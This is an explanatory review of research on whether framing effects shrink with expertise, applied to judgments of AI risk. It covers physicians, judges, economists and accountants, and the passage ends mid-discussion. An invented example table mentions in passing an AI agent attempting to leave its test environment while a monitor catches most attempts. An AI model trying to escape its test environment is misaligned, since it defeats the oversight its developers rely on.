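# Whether framing effects on AI risk judgments shrink with technical expertise

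## What is a framing effect, and what counts as technical expertise?

A framing effect is a difference in judgment or choice that comes from how someone presents a matter. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1980s, mostly with questions about medicine, money and public policy. Framing could also affect judgments of AI risk, meaning the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does serious harm through misuse or because people lose control of it, because nobody can check those judgments against a long record of past cases. Governments and journalists often ask the people who build machine learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) to assess this risk, so it matters whether wording affects those people less than it affects everyone else. That question is hard to settle, partly because "framing effect" and "technical expertise"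 each cover several different things.

The standard demonstration is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and the student has to choose between two programmes. In the version 152 students read, Program A saves 200 people, while Program B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people die, while under Program D there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of this group chose C, the sure option.

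But A and C are the same programme, since if 200 of the 600 live then 400 die, and B and D are also the same. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person could reasonably prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble. It is much harder to defend preferring the certain outcome when the options are described in terms of survivors and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment didn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have picked both A and D when given each version separately.

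Five years later, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman set out the principle of invariance, which these answers violate. It holds that a preference between options should not depend on how the options are described. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that they are the same. Theorists who gave up other axioms of rational choice kept this one, and one of Tversky and Kahneman's money problems gives a reason. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once, and 73% chose a sure gain of $240 together with a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that only 3% chose gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people were shown the combined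 amounts, all of them chose the better pair.

The two framings are arguably not equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400. When the political scientist James Druckman ran a version in which the sure option stated both how many would be saved and how many would die, the framing effect disappeared, according to Kühberger (2023) in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*. A larger test, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, paired 18 descriptions of the options in 81 ways, with 906 people online and 521 students. Part of the effect came from comparing a description of only the good outcomes with a description of only the bad ones. A considerable effect remained in the balanced design, so incomplete wording exaggerates the classic result but doesn't fully explain it.

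### Types of frame

In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) sorted experiments with positive and negative wordings into three groups, because they suspected that results were mixed because researchers used "framing" for different procedures. Risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, affects willingness to take a gamble. Attribute framing affects how people rate a single thing, such as minced beef labelled 80% lean or 20% fat. Goal framing affects how well a message persuades people to act, by stating either what they gain by acting or what they lose by not acting.

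All three are kinds of equivalence framing, which presents the same information in logically equivalent words. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguished this from emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses some true considerations over others, so the versions differ in content. His examples are political. For instance, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker presents it as an issue of free speech or of public safety. The AI examples in the table are invented.

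| Type of frame | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice (equivalence) | A flaw in AI software threatens 600 hospitals. One repair protects 200 of them; another has a one-in-three chance of protecting all 600, and otherwise protects none. | With one repair 400 hospitals fail; with the other there is a one-in-three chance that none fails, and otherwise all 600 do. |
| Attribute (equivalence) | A monitor catches 95% of an AI agent's attempts to leave its test environment. | The monitor misses 5% of the attempts. |
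| Goal (equivalence) | A company that tests a model before release gains a chance to find dangerous abilities. | A company that skips the tests loses a chance to find dangerous abilities. |
| Emphasis | An article on advanced AI dwells on systems that escape human control. | An article on advanced AI dwells on systems that discover new medicines. |

Most of what people call a "framing" of AI risk belongs in the bottom row. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons rather than with electricity, or opening a talk with job losses rather than extinction, gives the listener different things to think about. If she then changes her mind she may have been careless, or she may have heard a consideration that she had not weighed before, in which case the change is reasonable and is hard to tell apart from a persuasion effect, a change of view that an argument or a piece of evidence causes. Nobody can say the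 same of a manager who trusts the monitor at "catches 95%" and distrusts it at "misses 5%". (Some philosophers go further. Kühberger cites José Luis Bermúdez, who argues that it can be rational to value one act differently under two descriptions even while knowing that they describe the same act. Kühberger himself finds this hard to apply to a project with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure.)

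Survey questions can involve either kind of framing. Druckman discusses an old American poll in which 36% of respondents would admit reporters from Communist countries, compared with 73% when respondents first answered a question about American reporters working in Russia. The wording was the same both times, but the earlier question brought fairness to mind, so Druckman classes question order with emphasis frames. Similarly, two questions in a survey of machine learning researchers may look like rewordings of each other but be about different events.

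Framing research, like the talk about AI, uses emphasis frames more than equivalence frames. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis frames and about 20% used equivalence frames. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman report in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* that almost no work in political science has applied equivalence frames to actual problems and their possible solutions. So the experiments that would most cleanly reveal a bias in judgments of real risks are scarce.

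### How large framing effects are

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, pooled more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31 for framing in risky decisions. A repeat twenty years later, which corrected for journals publishing mostly positive results, gave 0.52. Kühberger estimates about 0.60 for close copies of the disease problem, and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries supports that figure.

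The typical framing effect is smaller than the one in the founding 1981 experiment. Across more than 40 studies of disease-type problems, 63% of people took the sure option in the version about gains and 41% in the version about losses, a gap of 22 points. A later study that varied the numbers, subject matter and layout found a gap of about 26 points. The 1981 gap was 50 points. A new sample of experts would therefore probably seem much less susceptible than the original students, even if they were as susceptible as the average person. A fair comparison needs lay people who answer the same question in the same study.

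Other types of framing have smaller or less reliable effects. Kühberger puts the effect of goal framing at around 0.10, which is too small for expertise to reduce by much. For attribute framing, he cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, in which positive wording had a strong effect on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on intentions (0.05). McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, and found an average effect of 0.50 when different people saw the different versions, but also found signs of publication bias.

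Political framing is perhaps the closest comparison to public argument about AI. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic studies where people saw competing frames. Researchers who follow the AI risk debate have seen competing frames for years, so if a new frame has only a small effect on them, that may have nothing to do with their technical training.

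### Four traits that pass for expertise

From here on, technical expertise means trained skill in building or studying machine learning systems. Topic familiarity means how much a person has read or thought about arguments on AI risk. A person can easily have one without the other. An engineer who has spent eight years making image classifiers run faster may never have met the argument that a capable system could resist being switched off. A philosopher who can't train a network may know the replies to that argument well.

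Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities. Actuaries and most machine learning researchers have it, but people can acquire it without studying machine learning. Seniority is rank and time in a field. It tends to come with a reputation, people to manage and sometimes a public record of opinions on the survey's subject. Any of these could make a person slower to change their judgment for reasons that have little to do with skill.

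The traits matter separately because each could affect responses to a different kind of frame. Numeracy should help with equivalence frames, since a person at ease with percentages can easily convert "misses 5%" into "catches 95%". The evidence for this is mixed. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) found that the frame had a large effect on less numerate people's choices beyond how attractive they rated each option, while those ratings accounted for nearly all of highly numerate people's choices. This shows that the two groups reach choices differently, but the frame may still have affected the ratings themselves. Kühberger cites the same paper as showing that numeracy makes little difference to framing, and he reports no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility.

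Familiarity should offer more protection against emphasis frames. A person who has read twenty articles about loss of control learns almost nothing from another one, so even if they had no technical skill, it would change their judgment less than a newcomer's.

Staff at an AI company differ from the general public in all four traits, so a study comparing the two groups could not show which trait caused a difference in framing effects, even if that difference were large and clear. To find out, a researcher would have to measure each trait separately or compare people who share one trait but differ in another, such as machine learning researchers who have read the arguments on AI risk and colleagues of the same rank who have not.

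### What would count as shrinkage

Let *e* stand for a level of expertise. Then

F(*e*) = mean judgment under frame A − mean judgment under frame B, among people at level *e*.

Frame A is the one that produces the higher lay judgment, so F(lay) is positive. The claim under examination is that F(expert) is smaller than F(lay) in absolute size, so a large expert shift in the opposite direction would not qualify. Immunity, meaning F(expert) = 0, would be a stronger claim. Tversky and Kahneman mentioned in 1981 that they had also seen the disease reversal among university faculty and physicians. This is evidence against immunity in those groups, but they gave no figures, so it doesn't show whether the effect was smaller there.

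Statisticians call this pattern moderation and test it as an interaction, which means they estimate the difference F(lay) − F(expert) and check whether chance could explain it. Finding a significant effect in the lay sample but not in the expert sample is not enough to conclude that experts are more resistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frame moves lay people by 10 points with a standard error of 3, and experts by 5 points with a standard error of 4. Only the lay effect is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 5 points with a standard error of 5, which chance could easily produce. This problem is common because expert samples are usually small.

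Whether framing effects shrink with expertise can also depend on the scale used to measure them. In another invented example, lay respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 40% on average under frame B and 55% under frame A, while experts put it at 5% and 10%. The shift is 15 percentage points for lay respondents and 5 for experts, so the effect is a third as large among experts. But changes in small probabilities count for more when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On that scale, the lay shift is 0.61 and the expert shift is 0.75, so experts look *more* susceptible. This is because moving from frame B to frame A multiplies the lay odds by about 1.8 and the expert odds by about 2.1, from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9.

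The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit questions about consequences, because expected harm is proportional to probability, while log-odds suit questions about belief, because a given piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Someone who says 5% can drop by at most 5 points, so a group that starts low will tend to look steady when shifts are measured in points. Log-odds can make tiny changes near zero look large. Moving from 0.1% to 0.2% is a shift of 0.69, which is larger than the lay shift above, and log-odds are undefined for an answer of 0%.

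How often the two scales give opposite results depends on how far apart the groups start. With the invented starting points of 40% for lay people and 5% for experts, any frame that raises the experts' estimate to between about 9% and 20% affects them less than lay people in percentage points but more in log-odds.

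## Do physicians and judges resist framing?

Physicians and judges both show framing effects, but it is harder to tell whether these effects are smaller than other people's. Medical researchers have given professionals and lay people the same materials in a few experiments. The main studies of judges had no lay group, so any claim that judges resist framing better than the public depends on comparing separate experiments.

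### Survival and mortality

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (*On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, 1982) asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read about the chance of living after each treatment, and others about the chance of dying. Tversky and Kahneman later gave the figures in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The mortality version presents the same outcomes as deaths, so 10 people die during or soon after surgery and nobody dies during radiation.

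Tversky and Kahneman report that patients, experienced physicians, and business students with statistical training were all much more likely to choose surgery over radiation when the outcomes were described in terms of survival rather than death. Overall, 18% of respondents chose radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. The effect was no smaller for the physicians or business students than for the patients. Since the groups answered the same questions, this is evidence against both the idea that the effect shrinks with expertise and the stronger idea that experts are immune.

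The physicians, though, were choosing for themselves rather than advising patients. Medical training helps someone understand what a 10% chance of dying in surgery involves, but it doesn't settle how much to give up now for better odds in five years. A physician considering her own death may be in much the same position as any other patient. The experiment therefore tests whether framing affects physicians' preferences about their own treatment, which is a little different from testing their clinical judgment.

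Respondents also chose surgery more often when McNeil and colleagues named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at various times. Naming a treatment adds information, because a physician who sees the word "surgery" can draw on what she knows about operations. Only the survival and mortality versions clearly qualify as equivalence framing.

### Relative and absolute risk

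Doctors may also see the same clinical trial result expressed in different ways. Suppose a drug lowers the chance of a heart attack from 2% to 1%. The relative risk reduction is the share of the original risk that the drug removes, (2 − 1)/2, or 50%. The absolute risk reduction is the difference, 2 − 1, or 1 percentage point. The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction, 1/0.01, or 100, which means a doctor has to treat 100 people to prevent one heart attack.

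Suppose another drug lowers the chance from 20% to 10%. The relative reduction is again 50%, but the absolute reduction is 10 points, and a doctor has to treat only 10 people to prevent one heart attack. If both drugs cause nausea, a patient could sensibly take the second and refuse the first, but she can't tell them apart from the phrase "halves the risk", which is true of both. Relative and absolute formats are therefore not strictly equivalent, because the relative figure leaves out the starting risk. A doctor who knows the disease can often supply that number, while a patient usually can't, so expertise ought to help with this format.

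Framing affects physicians' judgments too. Forrow and colleagues found that physicians were more inclined to treat high blood pressure and high cholesterol when they read the relative reduction in risk rather than the absolute reduction. Naylor and colleagues presented the results of a large heart trial in several ways, and physicians rated the treatment as much less effective when they saw the number needed to treat. In *The Effects of Information Framing on the Practices of Physicians*, McGettigan, Sly and colleagues (1999) found twelve articles reporting randomized trials of how framing affects doctors' opinions or intended practices. But trials that include only doctors can't show whether doctors are more or less susceptible to framing than their patients.

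A meta-analysis by Covey (2007) suggested that doctors and patients both overrate a treatment when they see its benefit in relative terms. Covey had to compare the two groups across separate studies because nobody had yet asked both the same questions about these ways of presenting benefit.

Researchers in Geneva then did so in two randomized postal surveys, published together in 2011. More than 1,400 doctors and 1,121 recently discharged hospital patients read about a trial of a new drug that saved more lives than the old one but caused more digestive side effects. Each person saw either one description of the benefit or all three together. The table gives the percentage who rated the new drug better than the old one.

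| How the survey described the benefit | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative reduction: mortality falls by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Doctors were no less susceptible to framing than patients, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Moving from the survival format to the relative one raised approval by 42 points among doctors and by about 38 among patients. On the log-odds scale the shifts were about 2.6 and 2.1, so the doctors' shift was larger on both scales. The two groups' responses to the formats did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.40), and doctors' responses didn't vary detectably with age or specialty.

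The trial's null result is fairly strong evidence that doctors have no large advantage with relative risk, because the sample was probably big enough to reveal one. If the researchers divided people evenly among the formats, about 240 doctors and 280 patients saw each, and the difference between the two groups' shifts has a standard error of about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a doctors' shift about 5 points smaller than the patients' to one about 14 points larger, and a 5-point reduction from 38 would be modest.

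The trial is much less informative about survival and mortality, the only two formats that are strictly equivalent. The shift between them was 16.5 points for doctors and 15.1 for patients, but by the same calculation, the doctors' true shift could be up to 10 points smaller than the patients', or about a third of its size.

The surveys also differed slightly, since only the doctors' version named the disease as HIV and mentioned statistical significance. About 22% of the patients who returned the questionnaire skipped this question, compared with 7% of the doctors, and the patients who skipped it tended to be older and less educated. If they would have been the most susceptible, their absence made patients look more resistant to framing than they are and hid an advantage for doctors. But among patients who did answer, education made no detectable difference to the size of the effect, so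 the skipped answers are probably not the whole explanation.

Counting only whether people called the drug better also hides how much the wording affected doctors' strong opinions. The Incidental Economist's *Framing Bias and More Information* noted that about two-thirds of the doctors who saw the relative reduction called the new drug "clearly better", compared with about half of the patients. Fewer than 10% of doctors called it that when they saw survival figures. Doctors may just be more willing to state a firm opinion about a drug, in which case their confidence made the effect of the wording larger.

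Training in statistics may reduce framing effects more than medical education does. *Training in Statistical Analysis Reduces the Framing Effect among Medical Students* describes medical students and young physicians in Argentina who answered framing questions before and after lessons in probability and sampling. Several framing effects became smaller, though not all in both groups, and attribute framing was among the hardest to remove. Because the participants had learned more statistics but had not advanced as doctors between the tests, the result is better evidence about numeracy than about medical expertise.

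### Clinical researchers reading about their own field

Most of these experiments ask doctors to react to a few numbers. AI researchers more often encounter claims about risk in arguments that present evidence and a conclusion and are written to persuade. The closest medical experiment to this is the SPIIN trial, which Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) report in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. "Spin" here means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show.

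Researchers collected abstracts of published cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the conclusion made the treatment sound promising. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then gave an original abstract to half of 300 clinicians and a rewritten one to the other half. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, these clinicians produced or checked this kind of evidence as randomized trial authors, trial investigators or reviewers.

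Readers of the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 than the other readers did (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They were also more interested in reading the full article, but they rated the trial as less rigorous. Some of them may have noticed that the conclusion went further than the data and lowered their rating of the trial, yet still overestimated the treatment's benefit. Spin did not significantly change how important readers thought the trial was or whether they thought anyone should run another.

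So people who write trials for a living can be swayed by how another researcher words a conclusion. But the confidence interval nearly reaches zero, so the true shift may be very small. The interval also implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 2.8 points, so the estimated shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation (a *d* of 0.25).

Framing seems to affect lay readers more than clinicians. In *Three Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating the Impact of “Spin” in Health News Stories*, Boutron and colleagues (2019) gave patients and carers news reports about drug studies with or without spin. Spin raised ratings of the treatment by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials in people and 2.3 for later randomized trials. These effects were roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, around three times the effect on the clinicians.

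That gap could reflect expertise, but it could easily reflect the materials instead, since the patients read news stories and the clinicians read abstracts. An abstract normally reports the main result next to the conclusion, so a careful reader can compare them, whereas a news story may include nothing to check the headline against. The spin in the news stories may also have been stronger. To separate these explanations, a study would need to give patients the same abstracts or give trial investigators the same news stories.

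In the first section's terms, spin is mostly emphasis framing, and it is close to ordinary persuasion. The expert reader uses an author's conclusion as evidence, which is often reasonable because the author knows the trial better than she does. In SPIIN, the conclusion was a poor guide because of how the experimenters chose the abstracts. A machine learning researcher reading an essay on loss of control has a harder job than these clinicians had, because there is usually no single main result to check the conclusion against.

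### Judges and settlement offers

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five kinds of error. Their framing problem was an invented copyright dispute about to go to trial. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning $200,000, and each side would pay $50,000 in legal fees if they didn't settle. Half the judges advised the plaintiff, who could settle by accepting $60,000, and half advised the defendant, who could settle by paying $140,000.

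Both offers beat the average result of a trial by the same amount. The plaintiff's expected gain from a trial is 0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000, or $10,000 less than the offer. The defendant's expected loss is 0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000, or $10,000 more than settling would cost. But settling gives the plaintiff a certain gain and the defendant a certain loss. As one would expect from the disease problem, the judges recommended settlement more often for the plaintiff.

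Guthrie and colleagues concluded that judges were "somewhat less susceptible" than lay decision makers to framing and to the inverse fallacy, which means confusing the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. They did not conclude this about the other three errors. They were comparing judges with lay people, not claiming that framing affected the judges less than other biases did.

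The study couldn't easily have supported that second claim. One of the other errors was anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Guthrie (2007), in *Misjudging*, reports that judges awarded an injured plaintiff an average of $1,249,000. Another group, who first had to rule on a meritless motion that mentioned a $75,000 minimum for federal cases, awarded an average of $882,000, nearly 30% less. There is no obvious way to compare the size of that bias with a gap in how often judges recommend settlement. The comparison would also depend on how far the anchor was from a sensible award and how different the two settlement frames felt.

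The experiment also did not give lay people the same test as the judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) later wrote in *Gains, Losses, and Judges* that the effect was smaller for judges than for others who had reviewed "similar problems". But similar problems can differ in the money at stake, the odds of winning and the description of the case, and the first section showed how much framing effects vary with such details. The judges may have been more resistant, but the comparison is too loose to establish that.

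Results for lawyers, who share much of a judge's training, are mixed. *Insurers, Illusions of Judgment & Litigation* (Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2006) cites Babcock and colleagues, who found that framing affected lawyers and non-lawyers about equally, and an experiment by Korobkin and Guthrie in which lawyers were less susceptible.

The clearest comparison of judges with lay people on the same materials concerns inadmissible evidence rather than framing. Guthrie describes an experiment by Landsman and Rakos in which Ohio judges and people called for jury service decided whether a company was liable for an exploding petrol container. Some of them also learned about a recall letter that a court had ruled inadmissible. Among judges, findings of liability rose from 0% to 25%, and among jurors they rose from about 9% to 27%. Judges have years of practice at setting inadmissible evidence aside, yet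 they moved about as far as the jurors. This is a reason not to assume that training judges to avoid a bias removes it.

### Five cases about gains and losses

Rachlinski and Wistrich later tested whether framing affects how judges decide legal claims. In eight experiments at judicial education conferences, they randomly gave each of 1,186 judges one of two versions of a case. The design and results varied, as the five cases below show.

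| Case and number of judges | Decision | Version about a missed gain | Version about a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant's pay (40) | Pay was unfair | 0% (5% rise, 12% inflation) | 45% (7% cut, no inflation) |
| Sale of a rare video game (49) | Cancel the sale | 41% (seller charged too little) | 82% (buyer paid too much) |
| Age discrimination (143) | Plaintiff wins | 14% (college did not hire him) | 30% (college fired him) |
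| Blindness after surgery (190) | Median damages | $1.5 million (hospital failed to restore sight) | $2.5 million (hospital caused loss of sight) |
| Broken flooring contract (245) | Average damages | $10,400 (contractor left for a better job) | $8,000 (contractor left to avoid a loss) |

The first four differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although one of the two tests on the damages for blindness fell just short of significance. The difference in the contract case was borderline (*p* = 0.06).

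The pay case is the closest to equivalence framing. In both versions the consultant could buy about 7% less than the year before (6.25% less in the version with a 5% raise and 12% inflation). Nine of the 20 judges who saw a pay cut thought it unfair, while none of the 20 who saw a raise did. An earlier experiment with 38 administrative law judges in New York gave a similar result. Of the judges who read about a landlord adding $50 to the rent for paying by credit card, 47% called the system unfair, compared with 5% of those who read about a landlord taking $50 off for paying in cash.

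The other cases change more than the wording. Someone who loses a job may be unable to pay a mortgage he took on because he had the job, and a man who has adapted to blindness is in a different position from one who is about to lose his sight. Rachlinski and Wistrich discuss several such alternative explanations, including that judges in the video game case might have suspected fraud by the seller who put a worthless game among the expensive ones. They reply that the stated facts make both parties honestly mistaken and that the same legal rule governs both versions. That is a good reason to think the judges should have ruled alike, but a judge who saw a difference was not making the same error as someone who prefers "saves 200" to "400 die".

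Lay people had already shown similar patterns in several of these areas. In the contract case, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that judges reacted less strongly than the lay adults in an earlier study by Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, but they explained why this difference may mean little. The lay adults imagined that the contractor had let them down and said what they ought to receive, while the judges set damages for someone else. Judges also know that contract law compensates a victim's losses without punishing the other side. Any of these differences could have weakened the effect without making judges better at resisting framing.

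Comparing new and experienced judges is another way to test whether framing effects shrink with experience, because all the judges read the same materials. In the blindness case, newly elected New York judges gave a median of $1.2 million for the failure to restore sight and $4 million for the loss of it. Members of the American Judges Association, with a median of 11 years on the bench, gave $1.5 million and $2.5 million. The gap between medians was smaller among the experienced judges, but the medians come from 71 and 103 judges whose awards varied enormously. The gap between average awards was larger among the experienced judges, at about 12%, compared with 4% among the new ones. Rachlinski and Wistrich found no significant effect of experience. Even a new judge has usually spent years as a lawyer, so this test compares levels of seniority within a profession more than experts with beginners.

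### Whether professionals take more care in real cases

All of this evidence comes from people answering questions about short descriptions. A doctor or judge might reasonably object that she takes more care when someone's life or money depends on her decision. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that a real case would contain far more information than theirs did. The trials in the review by McGettigan and colleagues measured opinions and intentions, which may not match what doctors do with patients. The Geneva researchers also thought framing might matter less when the reader might actually use the treatment.

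The objection is weaker for some experiments than for others. Doctors routinely read trial results and form opinions of drugs, and the SPIIN readers saw abstracts that journals had published. But outside the experiment, a reader could go on to the full article. Spin made the clinicians more interested in doing that, so it might sometimes lead them to the evidence that corrects it.

Even if real stakes reduce framing effects, they may not reduce them more for professionals. A patient choosing her own cancer treatment also has every reason to think hard. If stakes halved the effect in both groups, experts would still be no more resistant than lay people. The objection supports the claim that framing effects shrink with expertise only if taking care improves professionals' judgment more than lay people's, and none of these experiments tests that.

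Professional institutions, rather than expertise, may account for some resistance to framing. A judge hears lawyers for both sides describe the facts in their own favour, and a doctor can look up the absolute risk that an advertisement left out. In the Geneva trial, when people saw survival, mortality and relative reduction together, about 70% of doctors and 71% of patients preferred the new drug, close to the share who preferred it on the mortality figures alone. The full information brought patients' preferences in line with doctors', so the benefit came from having the numbers and apparently did not require medical training.

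Arguments over real treatments can still depend on how the treatments are described. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a drug combination that the National Cancer Institute gave to children with leukaemia in the 1960s. It cured one child in three but was so toxic that the other two died. Some doctors praised it and others called it barbaric. This is only an anecdote, and the critics may have already held different views of the treatment and chosen their words to match.

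The artificial setting of vignette experiments is less of a problem for AI risk than for medicine. The experiments may understate the care that doctors take at work, but they resemble the conditions under which machine learning researchers produce many of the risk estimates that other people quote. Researchers often give their probability of catastrophe in a survey or an interview, with little time to check the answer and no patient who will suffer if it is wrong.

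## Do scientists, economists and other analysts resist framing?

Economists, accountants, intelligence agents and philosophers work with numbers, risks or arguments, so in some ways they resemble machine learning researchers more than physicians and judges do. In most experiments, wording affects them about as much as it does students or less experienced colleagues. It had less effect on senior economists registering for a conference and expert tennis players choosing a shot, but both results have weaknesses.

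### Economists and a conference fee

The result that best supports the idea that framing effects shrink with expertise comes from people who might be expected to know about framing. *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* (Gächter, Orzen and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of goal framing that used the acceptance email for a 2006 conference in Nottingham. About half of the 120 participants read that a discounted fee was available until 10 July, while the rest read that the fee would include a penalty after that date. Registering late cost $50 more in both versions.

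The 45 people who qualified for the reduced PhD student fee counted as junior, and the other 75 as senior. The table shows how many registered early.

| | "Discount" email | "Penalty" email | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 67% (12 of 18) | 93% (25 of 27) | +26 points |
| Senior | 88% (38 of 43) | 81% (26 of 32) | −7 points |

The juniors' change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045) and the seniors' was not (*p* = 0.51). Gächter and colleagues tested whether the framing effect differed between the two groups and found the difference significant at the 5% level. Participants didn't know they were in an experiment and were making a real decision about money, so the usual objection to vignettes doesn't apply.

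But the result depends on very few people. Only eight juniors registered late, six of them after the "discount" email. If one of those six had registered on time, the *p*-value for juniors would have been about 0.10. The effect on juniors is also suspiciously large, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.0, ten times the 0.10 that Kühberger gives for goal framing. Small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the effect, so the true gap between juniors and seniors is probably well below the 33 points in the table.

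The seniors' result is weak evidence that they are immune to framing. With 75 people, the 95% confidence interval for their change runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 9. An ordinary goal-framing effect would have raised their early registrations by only about 2 points, which is too small to detect in a sample this size. Also, because 88% of them registered early after the "discount" email, the "penalty" email could have raised their rate by at most 12 points, compared with 33 for the juniors. This ceiling can't fully explain the result, though, because the seniors' rate fell slightly.

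Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed in who paid their fees. A professor with a research budget can often claim back $245 as easily as $195, whereas a PhD student may have a small travel allowance or none. Gächter and colleagues do not report who paid. If employers covered the seniors' fees, the seniors had less reason to care whether the $50 was a discount or a penalty. More of them might then have missed the deadline, but 85% registered early, compared with 82% of the juniors. They could have registered early out of habit, so these rates don't rule out that employers paid.

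Even taken at face value, the experiment compares levels of seniority within one profession. The juniors were researchers with papers accepted at the same conference, and many of them presumably knew what a framing effect was. The seniors probably had higher incomes and more experience of conference fees, and that experience is closer to topic familiarity than to technical skill. Someone who has registered for many conferences knows that late registration costs more, however the organisers describe the difference.

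### Practice with numbers and risky decisions

Intelligence agents seem to show the opposite pattern from the senior economists. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013) gave agents, college students and adults who had finished college 30 risky-choice problems, with outcomes described as gains or losses. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults, whom the researchers had selected to be similar to the students, were as susceptible as the students, and sometimes more so, but less than the agents.

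The study included only 36 agents, according to Medical News Today. Thirty problems give a fairly full picture of each person, but 36 people are too few to represent a profession. The middle group's results help a little, because they suggest that susceptibility may rise with experience in general, not only with intelligence work. When the researchers altered the task, the students looked as susceptible as the agents. The researchers had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that experienced people rely more on the gist of a choice than on its exact numbers.

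The agents' confidence makes the finding more troubling in practice. An official who receives a risk assessment may ask how sure the analyst is, and trust the assessment more if the analyst sounds confident. If experience increases confidence without reducing the effect of wording, asking that question won't help.

A later, much larger study of accountants gives a more precise answer. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, compared 259 certified public accountants with 648 college students. The accountants had practised for 11 years on average, mostly in audit and tax. Each person answered one problem about gains and one about losses. One of the two concerned a disease and the other a business decision. The instructions stressed that every number was exact, so participants had less reason to read "200 saved" as "at least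 200 saved".

Among students, 30% chose the risky option when the problem described gains and 65% when it described losses. Among accountants, the figures were 42% and 78%. Accountants chose it more often under both wordings, but the loss wording raised both groups' rates by about 35 points. The shifts were also similar in log-odds, at about 1.5 for students and 1.6 for accountants (*p* = 0.85 for the difference between groups).

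This null result is informative because the samples were large. Based on how many people switched between options, the difference between the two groups' shifts has a standard error of about 5 points. The accountants' true shift could be up to about 8 points smaller than the students', a gap of less than a quarter of the effect. Accountancy training is very unlikely to reduce framing effects by much, at least for problems like these.

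The accountants did not do better in their own field either. Framing effects were somewhat smaller for the business problems than for the disease problem, but the reduction was about the same for accountants and students (*p* = 0.87 for a difference between the groups). Accountants were also a little more confident than students, averaging 3.3 compared with 3.1 on a 1-to-5 scale.

The study is a weaker test of numeracy than the choice of profession suggests. Accountants study probability and expected value, and earlier tests had confirmed that they are highly numerate. But the students had almost the same spread of scores as the accountants on the cognitive reflection test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and both groups did better than most earlier samples. Accountants might still be more resistant to framing than a typical member of the public.

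But the students' scores give little reason to expect this. If careful checking were enough to remove the effect, the best scorers should have shifted least. The change of wording raised risky choices by 19 points among students who solved none of the puzzles and by 44 points among those who solved all three. The accountants' shifts showed no clear trend, at 33, 30, 56 and 25 points for scores of zero to three.

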